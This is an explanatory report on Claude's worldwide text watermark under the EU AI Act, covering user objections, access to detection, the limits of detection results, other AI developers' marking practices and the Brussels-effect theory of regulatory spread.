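- Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, thought that marks in code could raise questions about who had done the work or trigger penalty clauses in his contracts. He began looking at Chinese AI services.
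- Richard Echols, an AI consultant in the American state of Georgia, prepares business documents with Claude and objected to marks on material he had written himself.
- Santiago Alessandro Rivera Martínez, who founded a digital agency, was more concerned about depending on one supplier that could change the rules later.
- Stevan Bogosavljević, a software engineer in Montenegro, had already cancelled in July over quality and access to the best models. The watermark only confirmed his decision.

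The fear about code was the least justified, since code carries little of the watermark outside the comments. Echols and Villarroya had a better case, because translation and heavier editing do leave a watermark, and a client who sees a positive watermark result may not care that the ideas came from the author.

According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt*, which also drew on the Business Insider report, some users admitted that they objected because they did not want clients or teachers who expected human work to detect the AI in it. Their wish to hide it is hardly an argument against the watermark. A Reddit commenter quoted in Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* wrote that people who object to watermarks can only want to lie, which is unfair to the consultant who wrote her own report and had Claude translate it.

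Other people objected to the EU's influence. "Why should I, being a non EU citizen watermark my work", one of them asked on X. Information Age's *Anthropic’s Claude to watermark AI-generated text* identifies the writer as a software engineer who had cancelled their subscription. Anthropic's only public answer is that it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. That technical limitation does little to address the concerns of someone who objects on principle to living under rules made by a parliament they can't vote for.

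Writers and critics also objected on grounds of craft. John Gruber, who had never used Claude, was among the first, in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026). He supposed that the mark might be hidden characters, and insisted that a writing tool should pick the best words it can. Anthropic's explanation did not persuade him, and he returned to the subject in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* accused AI companies of treating words as interchangeable. The tests of text quality give these critics little support, at least for prose.

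Anthropic probably did not lose many other subscribers. Business Insider found dozens of posts on X from people who said they had cancelled, and some of those it interviewed supplied confirmations. Anthropic told the outlet that cancellations had not risen since the announcement. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) concluded that the backlash was real but that there was no evidence of material losses. Gizmodo was more dismissive, noting that people regularly announce on X that they are leaving one AI company or another.

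Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying that customers are staying, and its statement covered only the first few days, before anyone had received watermarked text. A freelancer who was unconcerned by the news in August might still have left in October after a client asked awkward questions, and the August figures would not include that departure.

Robert Stoneman and Bart Willemsen, analysts at the research firm Gartner, expect the watermark to lead some staff to switch to AI tools that their company has not approved, according to Information Age. A firm in Singapore that pays for Claude partly to keep control of its data would then have less control over it.

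### Who can run the check

In August, Anthropic said on its help page that it was working to let "users and other third parties" detect its marks. Renascence's *Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (2026) reported the first step towards this on 2 September. In December the text detector was still in what Anthropic calls a private preview. Organisations apply through a form, and Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time.

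Files are much easier to check. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a free public page that looks for a Content Credential from Claude. The check runs in the user's browser, so the file stays on the device. Finding a credential means that Claude may have made or processed the file, but it does not show that a particular person did anything with it. The page does not check text.

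The code requires signatories to make detection available in the Union, while Anthropic watermarks text worldwide. This appears to put users outside the EU at a disadvantage, since they receive watermarked text without any right to detect the watermark, but the list of eligible organisations on the help page reduces that disadvantage considerably.

| Who wants to check | In the EU | Outside the EU |
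|---|---|---|
| Private person with a text | No access | No access |
| Regulator, law enforcement, newsroom, fact-checker, independent researcher or educational organisation | Eligible | Apparently eligible |
| Civil society group | Eligible | Not on the list |
| Business checking its own Claude text to comply with the Act | Eligible if selected | Apparently eligible if selected |
| Anyone with a file | Free public checker | Free public checker |

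Among the groups that can apply, the page uses "EU" to describe only civil society groups. Read literally, it lets a newspaper in Manila or a university in Melbourne apply on the same terms as one in Vienna. A digital rights group in Nairobi seems to be excluded unless it also counts as a fact-checker or research body.

The law firm Freshfields notes that under the code a detection tool must either run on servers in the EU or run locally, and must comply with EU data protection law. A server in Frankfurt can still answer queries from Manila, but a newspaper there depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access. The company could remove non-EU organisations from the access list without breaking the code's explicit commitment on detection. A European newsroom has a stronger claim to access because the code names the media among the groups that should have it.

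Ordinary users can't test text for the watermark, even if they live in Europe. A student in Melbourne or Vienna can't test her essay before she hands it in, though her university may be able to test it afterwards. Access to testing therefore depends more on whether someone is judging a text or has written it than on whether they live in Europe. Freelancers have less to fear for now, because a typical private client is not on the list of those who can test.

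Watermarks that can't be read now could become readable later. GeekWire gives the example of a first-year student whose essay from this autumn still carries its watermark two years later, when somebody has a tool to read it. A freelancer's old work could also be identified this way, provided that Anthropic keeps the key.

### What a result means for a student or a freelancer

Suppose the student in Melbourne hands in a 2,000-word essay and the university's check comes back positive. The most likely explanation is that Claude chose many of the words at some stage. She may have asked Claude to write the whole essay, or only to translate it from her own Vietnamese. Gruber raised the possibility that someone could also quote a long marked passage without knowing that AI wrote it. The detector can't distinguish between these cases, and the university's rules may permit some of them.

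Lawyers face the same ambiguity. Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark* warns that the mark on a brief Claude only translated or polished may look no different from the mark on one it wrote from scratch.

The detector can also wrongly flag human writing. But the watermark's pattern depends on a secret key, so a student with a bland, tidy style is no more likely to be flagged than anyone else. This is an advantage over style detectors, which check for that kind of prose.

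Forgery is a more troubling possibility. According to United Nations University, researchers at ETH Zurich sent many queries to watermarked models and learned enough about the pattern to put it on text that people had written. Their attack, presented in 2024, succeeded more than 80% of the time and cost less than $50. The university reports no test of it on Claude's watermark, which may be harder to copy. Even so, a mark that outsiders might be able to forge should not be the only evidence in a disciplinary case.

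Drafts and notes would help the student answer the accusation, as would knowing exactly what the university tested. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code allows signatories to export a detection result with a digital signature, a timestamp and a hash (a short code that identifies the text). With that record, she could show, for instance, that the university had tested an early version or pasted in the wrong file.

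A negative result proves even less. For example, a translator in Belgrade may have a contract with a news agency that forbids AI. If the agency tests her work and finds no watermark, she may have translated every line herself, or she may have had Claude translate it and then revised it thoroughly. Neither she nor the agency can rely on the result as proof that she kept to the contract.

Sources disagree about how much revision removes the watermark. Monash Lens suggests that a few word substitutions are enough, while GeekWire cites research in which similar watermarks survived even strong paraphrasing, given enough text. The published method suggests something in between. In that method, each word's score depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one word spoils its own score and the next four. If a writer replaces one word in ten at random, and each word is a single token, about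 59% of the scores survive (0.9⁵). If she replaces one in four, about 24% survive. A long essay could remain detectable after the lighter edit, but a few paragraphs probably would not.

The watermark therefore burdens honest users more than those who set out to evade it. A student who wants to cheat can run Claude's text through a second AI or use a model without a watermark, while a student who had Claude translate her own ideas, and saw nothing to hide, hands in a marked essay. Monash Lens warns, with good reason, that people may come to treat the watermark as proof of wrongdoing while technically skilled users escape suspicion more easily than before.

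### What readers, researchers and fact-checkers gain

Much of what people in the Philippines read comes from other people in the Philippines. If Anthropic watermarked text only for users in the EU, the text on a local website full of Claude's articles would normally be unmarked, and a fact-checker in Manila would have no watermark to look for. Worldwide marking benefits readers outside Europe even if their own governments never asked for it.

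The fact-checker might find the same rumour, in different words, on thirty local news sites that claim to have their own reporters. If the stories on twenty of those sites tested positive, that would be good evidence that Claude had written or reworked them. The results would not show that the rumour is false, or who was behind it, since the mark contains no user data. But she would have a reason to ask the sites who their reporters are, and stronger evidence to publish than an impression that the prose sounded artificial.

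T J Thomson, who researches digital media at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that watermarks are "much more precise and reliable" for a particular model than general-purpose detectors. This also helps people who never use AI. An editor who can check for a watermark has less excuse to reject a writer over suspicious phrasing, although a negative result doesn't prove the writer didn't use AI.

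Researchers may gain the most, because they can often do without a verdict on any single text. If a detector finds a share d of marked texts and wrongly flags a share f of the others, they can correct for both errors:

Share of marked texts = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

A team in Jakarta might test 10,000 news articles and find that the detector flags 900. If the detector catches 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flags 1% of the others, Claude wrote about 10% of the collection. The team wouldn't know which of the flagged articles were the roughly 90 false alarms, but its estimate for the whole collection would still be sound. With access to the detector, the team could measure these error rates itself by testing articles it had Claude write and articles from before such models existed. Because the marking is worldwide, the team could repeat the test every few months to see how quickly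 Claude's share of the news was growing in Indonesia, just as a team in Italy could.

Supporters quoted by 凤凰网科技 also hope that watermarks will help developers keep AI text out of the data they use to train new models, since repeated training on such text can make models worse. This works only for a developer that can run the detector over enormous amounts of text, which for Claude's watermark mainly means Anthropic.

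Most readers can't use the detector, so they benefit indirectly, through journalists and researchers who can. Aadit Sheth, co-founder of a communications firm, argued on X that an audience should be able to tell whether a text reflects a person's own thinking. In July, Chris Best, who runs the newsletter platform Substack, had described the same problem as a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get, especially when they unknowingly give their attention to something with no human thought behind it. GeekWire's columnist replied that a watermark can't address that harm because it doesn't distinguish careful work from junk. That is true of the mark on its own, but a reader who subscribes to a newsletter for its author's personal reflections might well want to know that every issue for a year had tested positive for the watermark, however polished the prose.

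The gain is limited to one company's models. Thomson regards the lack of detectors that work across companies as a major problem, and the fact-checker in Manila would face it too. After finding no trace of Claude on the other ten websites, she would have to check them again with the next developer's tool, if that developer let her use it.

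## What the other signatories have done

Another developer's tool could help the fact-checker in Manila only if that developer marks its text. In its August post about the watermark, Anthropic wrote that other major developers had signed the same code and "will be implementing their own watermarks". It named no companies, gave no dates, and did not say that the others would mark text worldwide.

Anthropic's prediction about its competitors was fairly safe, because a company that signs the provider section of the code commits to watermarking chat text of more than 200 tokens. But some of Anthropic's readers were customers threatening to leave, and the prediction implied that they would find watermarks elsewhere too. For customers in the United States, that is true only if the competitors also watermark text there.

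### The list of signatories

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small or recently founded companies. When the European Commission updated its list on 18 November, the number had risen to 266. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

Most signatories don't develop AI models. The deployers include the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors, several Greek news sites and a number of advertising agencies. The Commission also lets companies that sell marking and detection technology sign the provider section. Other providers on the list generate video, images or voices but no chat text. The well-known developers of text models are Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

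Several large developers were missing from the signatories in November: Amazon, Apple, the chip company Nvidia, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In 2025, Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reported that xAI and Google would follow the separate code for general-purpose models, with strong reservations. Google has signed this code as well.

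### Google marked text before it had to

Google DeepMind has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every, so Google began about two years before Article 50(2) applied. The name "SynthID" can be confusing because, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), it covers a family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text, and a company can use one without the others.

Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship* reported in August that Google marks text from the Gemini app and website. The marking is probably worldwide, because the article mentions no regional limit and, when Google began, no European duty gave it a reason to set one. It is less clear whether Google also marks text that other companies generate with Gemini through its developer interface. If it doesn't, hotel descriptions that a travel site generates that way would not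 carry the watermark.

Google signed the code on 24 July, nine days before the duty began. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) presented the signature as support for the responsible use of AI in Europe. According to Search Engine Journal, Google also warned in the post that adding more rules while the technology was still developing could undermine Europe's competitiveness goals. PPC Land described parts of the post as openly critical of the regime Google was joining.

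Google had been blunter during the drafting. It had considered the first draft too prescriptive and inflexible. In its response to the second, now in the German parliament's lobby register, it welcomed many of the changes but complained that numerous provisions still had no clear legal basis in the Act or were disproportionate or uncertain. Google was already watermarking Gemini's text, so its complaint was about how much the code would prescribe rather than about watermarking itself.

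So Google already fit the prediction when Anthropic made it. Of the five large competitors, only Google appears to watermark text by default for users in Chicago.

### OpenAI marks text in the EU and offers the watermark elsewhere

OpenAI supported the code early. In June, it wrote that it had contributed to the drafting and had attached Content Credentials to images since 2024. Marking text took much longer. In early September, OpenAI's provenance page listed marks for images and audio and described marking text as a goal. *EU AI Act*, its guidance for business customers from about the same time, mentioned watermarks only for images and audio.

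OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. Like Claude's, it is a pattern in word choice. OpenAI limited it to eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, on all plans, and let developers anywhere opt in for certain models. The company was also working with its cloud partners to add watermarking for customers who reach its models through them.

Rijo points out that OpenAI's documents did not explain who or what counts as eligible, or name the models that developers could use. A ChatGPT user in Vienna therefore couldn't tell from the announcement whether her text would have the watermark.

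OpenAI apparently used the transition period for all of ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic marked new models from launch. ChatGPT's text in the EU also needed a mark by 2 December.

OpenAI disclosed more than Anthropic about how well its watermark works. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Results for mathematics were substantially worse. Editing reduced detection the most. After a quarter of the words were changed, the detector found only 17% of the marked passages.

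The 80% is twice what Nemecek and colleagues measured with the public version of SynthID-Text at the same length. The two tests used different models, texts and detectors, so this doesn't prove that textGrain is twice as good. OpenAI says its method matched or exceeded the others it tried, including SynthID's text watermark, but it published no figures for that comparison. It planned to release the technology as open source, which would let outsiders run the comparison themselves.

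OpenAI called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and wrote that views on its benefits and responsible uses were still developing. It wanted the regional launch to give it "room to learn" from real use. Abu-Fadel noted the day after the announcement that the company had not said whether the watermark would ever become the worldwide default.

OpenAI has therefore done what Anthropic predicted, but a customer who objects to Claude's watermark could still benefit from switching to ChatGPT. Under this plan, a consultant in Chicago would get unmarked text, while one in Lyon would normally still get watermarked text.

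The plan also leaves a gap inside Europe. Suppose a start-up in Tallinn builds a letter-writing service on OpenAI's models and never learns about the option. Its letters will have no watermark unless the start-up adds one, and under the Act the start-up is responsible for the missing mark.

### Microsoft, Meta and Mistral

There is much less evidence about the other three companies. All of them signed the provider section, but that shows only that they have promised to mark their text. Search Engine Journal looked for text-marking policies in Microsoft's and Meta's official materials and had found none by 13 August. OpenAI's pages would have given much the same impression at the time. The search took place more than three months before the transition period's December deadline, so it does not show that Microsoft and Meta missed that deadline.

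Microsoft is a complicated case because it also sells access to other companies' models. Text from Claude on its Foundry service already has Anthropic's watermark. If Microsoft builds its own product on an OpenAI model, it may be able to switch on textGrain instead of inventing a watermark. The prediction was that companies would implement "their own" watermarks, but the code allows a system provider to rely on the model developer's mark.

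By signing, the French developer Mistral committed to watermarking longer chat text in the systems it offers in the EU. The signature is the only firm evidence of what Mistral has done, and it does not show which products have a watermark or since when.

| Company | Is chat text marked? | Where | Since | Who can check text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, in its own products and through cloud partners | Worldwide | September 2026 for new models | Selected organisations |
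| Google | Yes, in the Gemini app and website | Apparently worldwide | 2024 | Not the public; its open detector takes only other media |
| OpenAI | Yes, in ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users | EU | Rollout announced in October 2026 | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| OpenAI, developer interface | Only if the customer opts in | Worldwide | October 2026 | As above |
| Microsoft | Promised; practice unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
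| Meta | Promised; practice unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Mistral | Promised; practice unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

On this evidence, the prediction has come true for Google and OpenAI and is still unsettled for the other three. A stronger prediction, that all five would watermark text worldwide by default as Anthropic does, would already have failed, because OpenAI explicitly decided against it at launch.

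### Detection lags behind marking

In August, Axios expected the December deadline to make clearer how the biggest companies would mark their output. On the eve of the deadline, a headline in the French press raised expectations further by announcing that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produced from the next day (Jonniaux, 2026, *AI Act*). The headline was too sweeping, since the duty has exceptions and had applied to newer systems since August. On the day itself, Byrne reported that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had generated a text.

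The companies are further ahead with other media. On 7 October Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone for images, video and audio (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). One upload can reveal marks from several developers. Google deletes uploads after the check but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours, and it prohibits bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). A research team therefore couldn't use the detector to survey 10,000 photographs.

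In August, Indicator tested the public tools for images and video at 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that the tools needed work. It left Anthropic out because Claude doesn't generate photorealistic images or videos. Indicator noted that California law already required large providers to offer such tools, so the EU is not solely responsible for the ones that exist.

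OpenAI said it kept its text detector off the public web because of the risk of false alarms and missed watermarks. The tool detects only OpenAI's watermark, so it can't identify text from Claude or Gemini. Text watermarks are still far from the interoperability that the Act calls for.

A shared service that passes each query to every company's detector would be convenient, but it would raise more false alarms than any one detector. If it consults 20 detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a text written entirely by a person is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To bring the overall rate down to 1%, each detector would have to limit its false alarms to about 0.05%. With thresholds that strict, the detectors would miss more watermarked text.

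### Developers that did not sign

Companies that haven't signed the code must meet the same legal standards, as eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* points out. If xAI offers Grok to people in the EU, Article 50(2) applies to Grok's text just as it does to Claude's. It also applies to a chatbot that DeepSeek runs on its own servers and offers to Europeans. A Czech freelancer who switches from Claude to a Chinese service may get unmarked text if the company ignores the rule, but the rule still applies to that service.

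A company that has not signed the code may still mark its output. Google named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in its work on SynthID. Of these, only OpenAI was on the Commission's list in November. Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that the detector would "soon" work with Apple's models as well. That report concerns media such as images, so it is not evidence that Apple watermarks text. It does show that a company can adopt a signatory's technology without accepting the code's commitments.

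Amazon has not signed, but it sells access to Claude models whose text carries Anthropic's watermark. For a newsroom in Madrid that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic's signature matters more than Amazon's absence from the list. Amazon would still have to find its own solution for systems it builds on its own models.

### Open-weight models

Whoever runs a model controls its watermark. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, because the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released models this way, and so has Google with its Gemma family.

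Claude's users can't remove the watermark step because Anthropic runs the software that picks the words. Someone who downloads Mistral's weights runs their own software and can skip the watermark by using ordinary random numbers, as Nemecek and colleagues did for the unmarked half of their comparisons.

A developer could try to train a preference for certain words into the weights, so that the pattern comes with the download. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which might weaken or erase the pattern. A publicly known pattern would also be easier to imitate than one that depends on a secret key.

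The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its rules, but Article 2(12) withholds that exemption from systems covered by Article 50. If a publisher in Lyon downloads an open model and turns it into a writing assistant for its customers, the publisher is the provider and must mark the assistant's text, whether or not the model's developer signed the code. Google has released the software for SynthID's text watermark as open source, so the publisher wouldn't have to invent a method, but it would still have to choose a key, keep it secret and give people a way to detect the mark.

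Each new provider that builds on an open model and watermarks with its own key would make detection harder. If 200 small companies did this with the same model, someone checking whether a text came from it might need 200 detectors. Marking at the level of the model has a considerable practical advantage for a hosted service such as Claude, because one key can cover text from thousands of customers' products.

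A person who runs an open model at home and doesn't offer it to anyone else probably has no duty to mark its text. If she posts an essay written with it, a detector for Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT will find no watermark. This limits what Anthropic's prediction could have meant even if every signatory had followed its example, because a signatory can watermark its own chatbot everywhere and still publish a model whose users decide whether to mark its text.

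## Whether this is a case of the Brussels effect

Anthropic and OpenAI both watermark text to comply with the same EU rule, but Anthropic does so worldwide, while OpenAI by default does so only for users in the EU. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, either because companies adopt them everywhere (de facto) or because other states copy them (de jure). Claude's watermark looks like a clear de facto case, although Anthropic's reasons only partly match the fairly specific ones the theory gives for why companies apply EU rules everywhere.

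### Bradford's theory

Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, set out the theory in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and expanded it into a book in 2020. She argues that the EU sets standards for companies around the world without negotiating treaties or making threats, because companies must adapt their products to sell them in Europe and then often find it simpler or cheaper to sell the adapted products everywhere. Many of these companies would have preferred a laxer rule.

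*Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of Bradford's 2012 article, gives five conditions:

- The market is so large that companies won't give it up. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe and could largely ignore EU recycling rules that affected their Japanese and Korean competitors.
- The authorities have the expertise and the powers to enforce their rules.
- They prefer strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too.
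- The rules apply to "inelastic" targets, which can't move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, whereas investors can take their money elsewhere.
- The company finds it impossible, or not worth the cost, to follow different rules in different markets. This is non-divisibility.

The first four conditions give the EU power over foreign companies that sell in Europe. A rule spreads to other markets only if the fifth holds as well.

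Non-divisibility can be legal, technical or economic. Mergers are legally non-divisible because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended everywhere, even though the American authorities had cleared it. Technical non-divisibility means that a company can't separate its operations by region, as Bradford believed was true of Google's data collection. Economic non-divisibility means that separation is possible but too expensive. Dow Chemical, for example, brought all its production into line with EU chemicals rules.

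When companies can cheaply separate their European business from the rest, they follow the EU rule only in Europe. Film distributors separated markets by giving DVDs different region codes, and multinational employers follow each country's labour laws.

Bradford adds another motive in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), an interview about her book. Some companies could separate their markets but choose not to, because they want a uniform brand or don't want to seem to care more about Europeans than about other customers.

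A de jure effect can follow when companies that already obey the EU rule lobby their own governments to impose it on their domestic competitors. Governments may also copy EU law because it offers them a detailed template.

The legal analysis *EU AI Act: Will there be Brussels effect(s)?* distinguishes both effects from a law's direct reach abroad. If Claude drafts a letter in Chicago for a client in Lyon, the AI Act covers the text, and marking it is ordinary compliance. A memo that never leaves Chicago is a better test of the Brussels effect, because the Act probably doesn't require a mark on it. If a court decided that the Act covers everything a system on the EU market writes, the worldwide watermark would be an example of direct legal reach instead.

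### The first four conditions

Anthropic kept Claude on sale in the EU when the duty began, so it evidently considered the market worth the cost of compliance. This is weak evidence of the market's influence, because the watermark costs very little to run. A rule that forced Anthropic to retrain its models would have been a stronger test.

The EU formally has the regulatory capacity, since the AI Office can impose fines based on worldwide turnover and restrict a system's sale. But Article 50(2) has applied only since August, and companies don't yet know how severely the Office will treat missing marks.

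The rule is strict about what must carry machine-readable marks, covering text as well as images, video and audio. It is less strict about how well the marks must work, requiring only what is technically feasible.

The rule's targets are inelastic in the sense that Anthropic can't escape it by moving its offices or servers, because the duty depends on where it offers Claude and where people use the output. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adds that demand outside the EU also matters, because a company has a reason to offer foreign customers a different version if they dislike the compliant product and can easily buy another. A freelancer in Montenegro who objects to Claude's watermark can switch to an unmarked model fairly easily, though there is no evidence so far that many customers have left.

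### Whether the watermark is divisible

Siegmann and Anderljung, then researchers at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain divisibility in terms of "forking", or splitting a product into separate versions. A company that must fork early in development, for instance by training a second model on different data, has to maintain two expensive products. Forking late costs much less, as when Tesla used a software update to limit its Autopilot driving software in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

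Anthropic can switch Claude's watermark on or off without changing the model, so a European version and a version for everywhere else could be identical until almost the last step. If the cost of building two versions were all that mattered, the theory of the Brussels effect would predict a watermark only in Europe.

Bradford's example of genetically modified crops better explains why Anthropic watermarks Claude worldwide. American farmers could in principle grow EU-approved varieties for export and other varieties for sale at home. But pollen drifts between fields, and keeping the harvests apart requires separate equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some farmers therefore grow only EU-approved varieties, wherever they sell them.

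Anthropic can easily generate both watermarked and unwatermarked text, just as a farmer can easily grow two crops. In both cases, keeping the two apart afterwards is hard. Anthropic has less control than a farmer, who can follow a harvest to the port, because it doesn't know where a user sends a paragraph after copying it from the chat window.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected such sorting to be cheap. They thought a good-faith effort, such as checking customers' IP addresses, would probably be enough. But they also recognised that strict enforcement would make mistakes expensive and push companies to spend more on accuracy. A simple inequality expresses the trade-off. Separate versions are worthwhile if

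G > S + p × L

Here G is the extra profit from leaving text outside the EU unmarked, S is the cost of sorting, p is the chance of a penalty for missed marks, and L is the size of that penalty.

A company with a turnover of 5 billion euros faces a maximum fine of 150 million. Suppose sorting would cost it 2 million euros and unmarked text would bring in an extra 5 million in profit. If the company puts the chance of the maximum fine at 5%, the sorting cost and the expected fine add up to 9.5 million euros, which is more than the extra profit, so it should mark everything. At 1%, they add up to 3.5 million, and separate versions are more profitable. Two companies with the same technology and the same possible fine can therefore sensibly make opposite decisions if they estimate the chance of a fine differently.

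At launch, the watermark was economically non-divisible for Anthropic, mainly because of the legal risk of failing to separate EU from non-EU uses correctly. That may well be the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose regional default shows that AI text in general can be divided by market.

### A worldwide practice that may be temporary

Anthropic says it is still looking for a durable way to limit the watermark by region, so the worldwide practice could end. It could still be a case of the Brussels effect, because in Bradford's account the effect occurs when a company that has adapted to the EU's rule decides to apply the same standard worldwide, and she sets no minimum period. She also expected some cases to end. In 2014 she wrote that technology might one day let internet companies separate what they could not separate then, and in 2021 she listed geo-blocking, which restricts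 an online service by the user's location, among the threats to the effect.

A temporary case is weaker evidence of European influence, though. A chemicals company that has reformulated its products would have to change its production again to go back, whereas Anthropic would only have to stop using the key for some requests. Text that Claude had already written would still be marked.

The theory can also become too flexible. One can call the watermark non-divisible if Anthropic keeps marking everywhere, and say it has become divisible if the company narrows the scope. The theory is useful here only if it predicts what would change the company's decision. The inequality suggests that the decision could change if customers outside the EU leave in large numbers, or if the AI Office accepts OpenAI's method of choosing which users' text to mark. The AI Office's acceptance would remove much of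 the legal reason for marking a memo in Chicago. If Anthropic still marked everything a year later, simplicity or a belief in transparency would explain it better than fear of a fine.

### Microsoft in 2018 and Apple in 2024

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the usual example of a Brussels effect in technology. Four days before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Microsoft (2018) promised to extend the regulation's central rights to all its consumer customers worldwide, who would be able to find out what data Microsoft had collected about them, correct it, delete it or take it to another company.

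Microsoft presented this as a matter of principle, calling privacy a fundamental human right and noting that it had advocated a national privacy law in the United States since 2005. It also had a commercial interest, and used the same announcement to promote its cloud as an efficient way for other businesses to comply with the GDPR.

The Associated Press's *Microsoft pledges to extend EU data rights worldwide* (2018) reported that some other companies offered the new options only to people in the EU. Facebook offered the same settings and controls everywhere but did not promise everyone European-style rights. Since others could separate their EU users from the rest, Microsoft presumably could have too. Its decision fits Bradford's point about reputation better than it fits a technical explanation.

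Apple, by contrast, limited most of its changes under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest digital platforms to open up to competitors, to the EU. Apple (2024) announced that from March 2024 iPhone users in the 27 EU countries would be able to install apps from alternative marketplaces, and that developers could use other payment systems and browser engines there. Apple's developer documentation, *Update on apps distributed in the European Union*, confirms that these changes apply only to apps distributed to users in the EU. Apple made a few other changes worldwide, including new options for game streaming and more than 50 reports for developers.

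Apple warned that the European changes would expose users to malware, fraud and scams, so it could hardly present them as a benefit to users elsewhere. It also had money at stake, because its commission on digital goods and services fell to 10% or 17% under the optional new terms in the EU.

| | Microsoft | Apple | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | GDPR | Digital Markets Act | AI Act, Article 50(2) |
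| Could it separate the EU? | Probably, since others did | Yes | Customers roughly, texts not reliably |
| Likely cost of a worldwide rule | More requests from users | Less control over apps, perhaps lower commissions | Little computing, some unhappy customers |
| Public explanation | Privacy is a human right | The law requires the changes in the EU | No durable way to limit the mark by region |
| Scope | All consumer customers worldwide | EU, with a few extras elsewhere | Worldwide at launch |

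Anthropic reached a similar result to Microsoft's, but for different reasons. Microsoft gave people rights that they could ignore, and made the worldwide scope a selling point. Claude's users can't decline the watermark, and Anthropic said its scope was worldwide because a tool was missing. Apple's case shows that a company tends to separate its markets when it can do so easily and has a strong reason to.

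Microsoft was probably not typical even under the GDPR. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* tracked the privacy policies of almost 700 web pages for two years from November 2017. Most American online services gave European consumers more protection than American consumers. The "California effect" in the title is the older idea behind Bradford's theory, that manufacturers follow California's strict rules throughout the United States because uniform production is cheaper. Frankenreiter concluded that such cost savings may matter less in data privacy than is commonly assumed.

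A privacy policy shows what a company promises, which may differ from what its website does. Measurements of websites' behaviour give the theory more support. After the GDPR took effect, even non-EU sites serving people outside the EU contacted fewer third-party domains. A company may reserve formal rights for Europeans and still run much the same website for everybody, so both findings can be true.

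### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. They thought a de facto effect was likely for parts of the law, especially for large American companies whose systems the draft classed as high-risk, such as some tools for managing workers. They also expected other jurisdictions to adopt some EU-inspired rules.

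The draft's transparency rules would have made companies tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot or with realistic AI-generated images, audio or video, but the draft did not require anyone to put machine-readable marks in text. Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a "modest chance" that companies would display such labels outside Europe. A company could cheaply show the label only to users with European IP addresses, so cost would not force it to use one version worldwide. But leaving labels off elsewhere might come to look dishonest, and customers might punish the double standard. They noted that Alex Engler, another researcher, thought a worldwide effect was more likely.

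Anthropic's watermark spread for almost the opposite reason. Many of the customers who complained in August would have welcomed a double standard. The reasons differ because the marks are added at different times. A website adds a visible label when somebody opens the page, when it can check roughly where the visitor is. Claude has to add a watermark while writing, before anyone knows who the readers will be. The forecast was reasonable for the labels in the draft, but it doesn't fit the watermark in the final law well.

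Their discussion of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, was closer to what happened. They expected some developers to ensure that products built on their models would meet certain EU requirements by default. They were thinking mainly of the high-risk rules, but marking text at the model level does the same for the marking requirement.

They also thought worldwide compliance would be easier in industries with only a few large companies, because none is at a disadvantage if all of them comply worldwide. Google and Facebook had applied an EU code on illegal hate speech worldwide. Only a few companies develop leading AI models, too, but OpenAI's default is regional, which puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, at least among customers outside Europe who want unmarked text.

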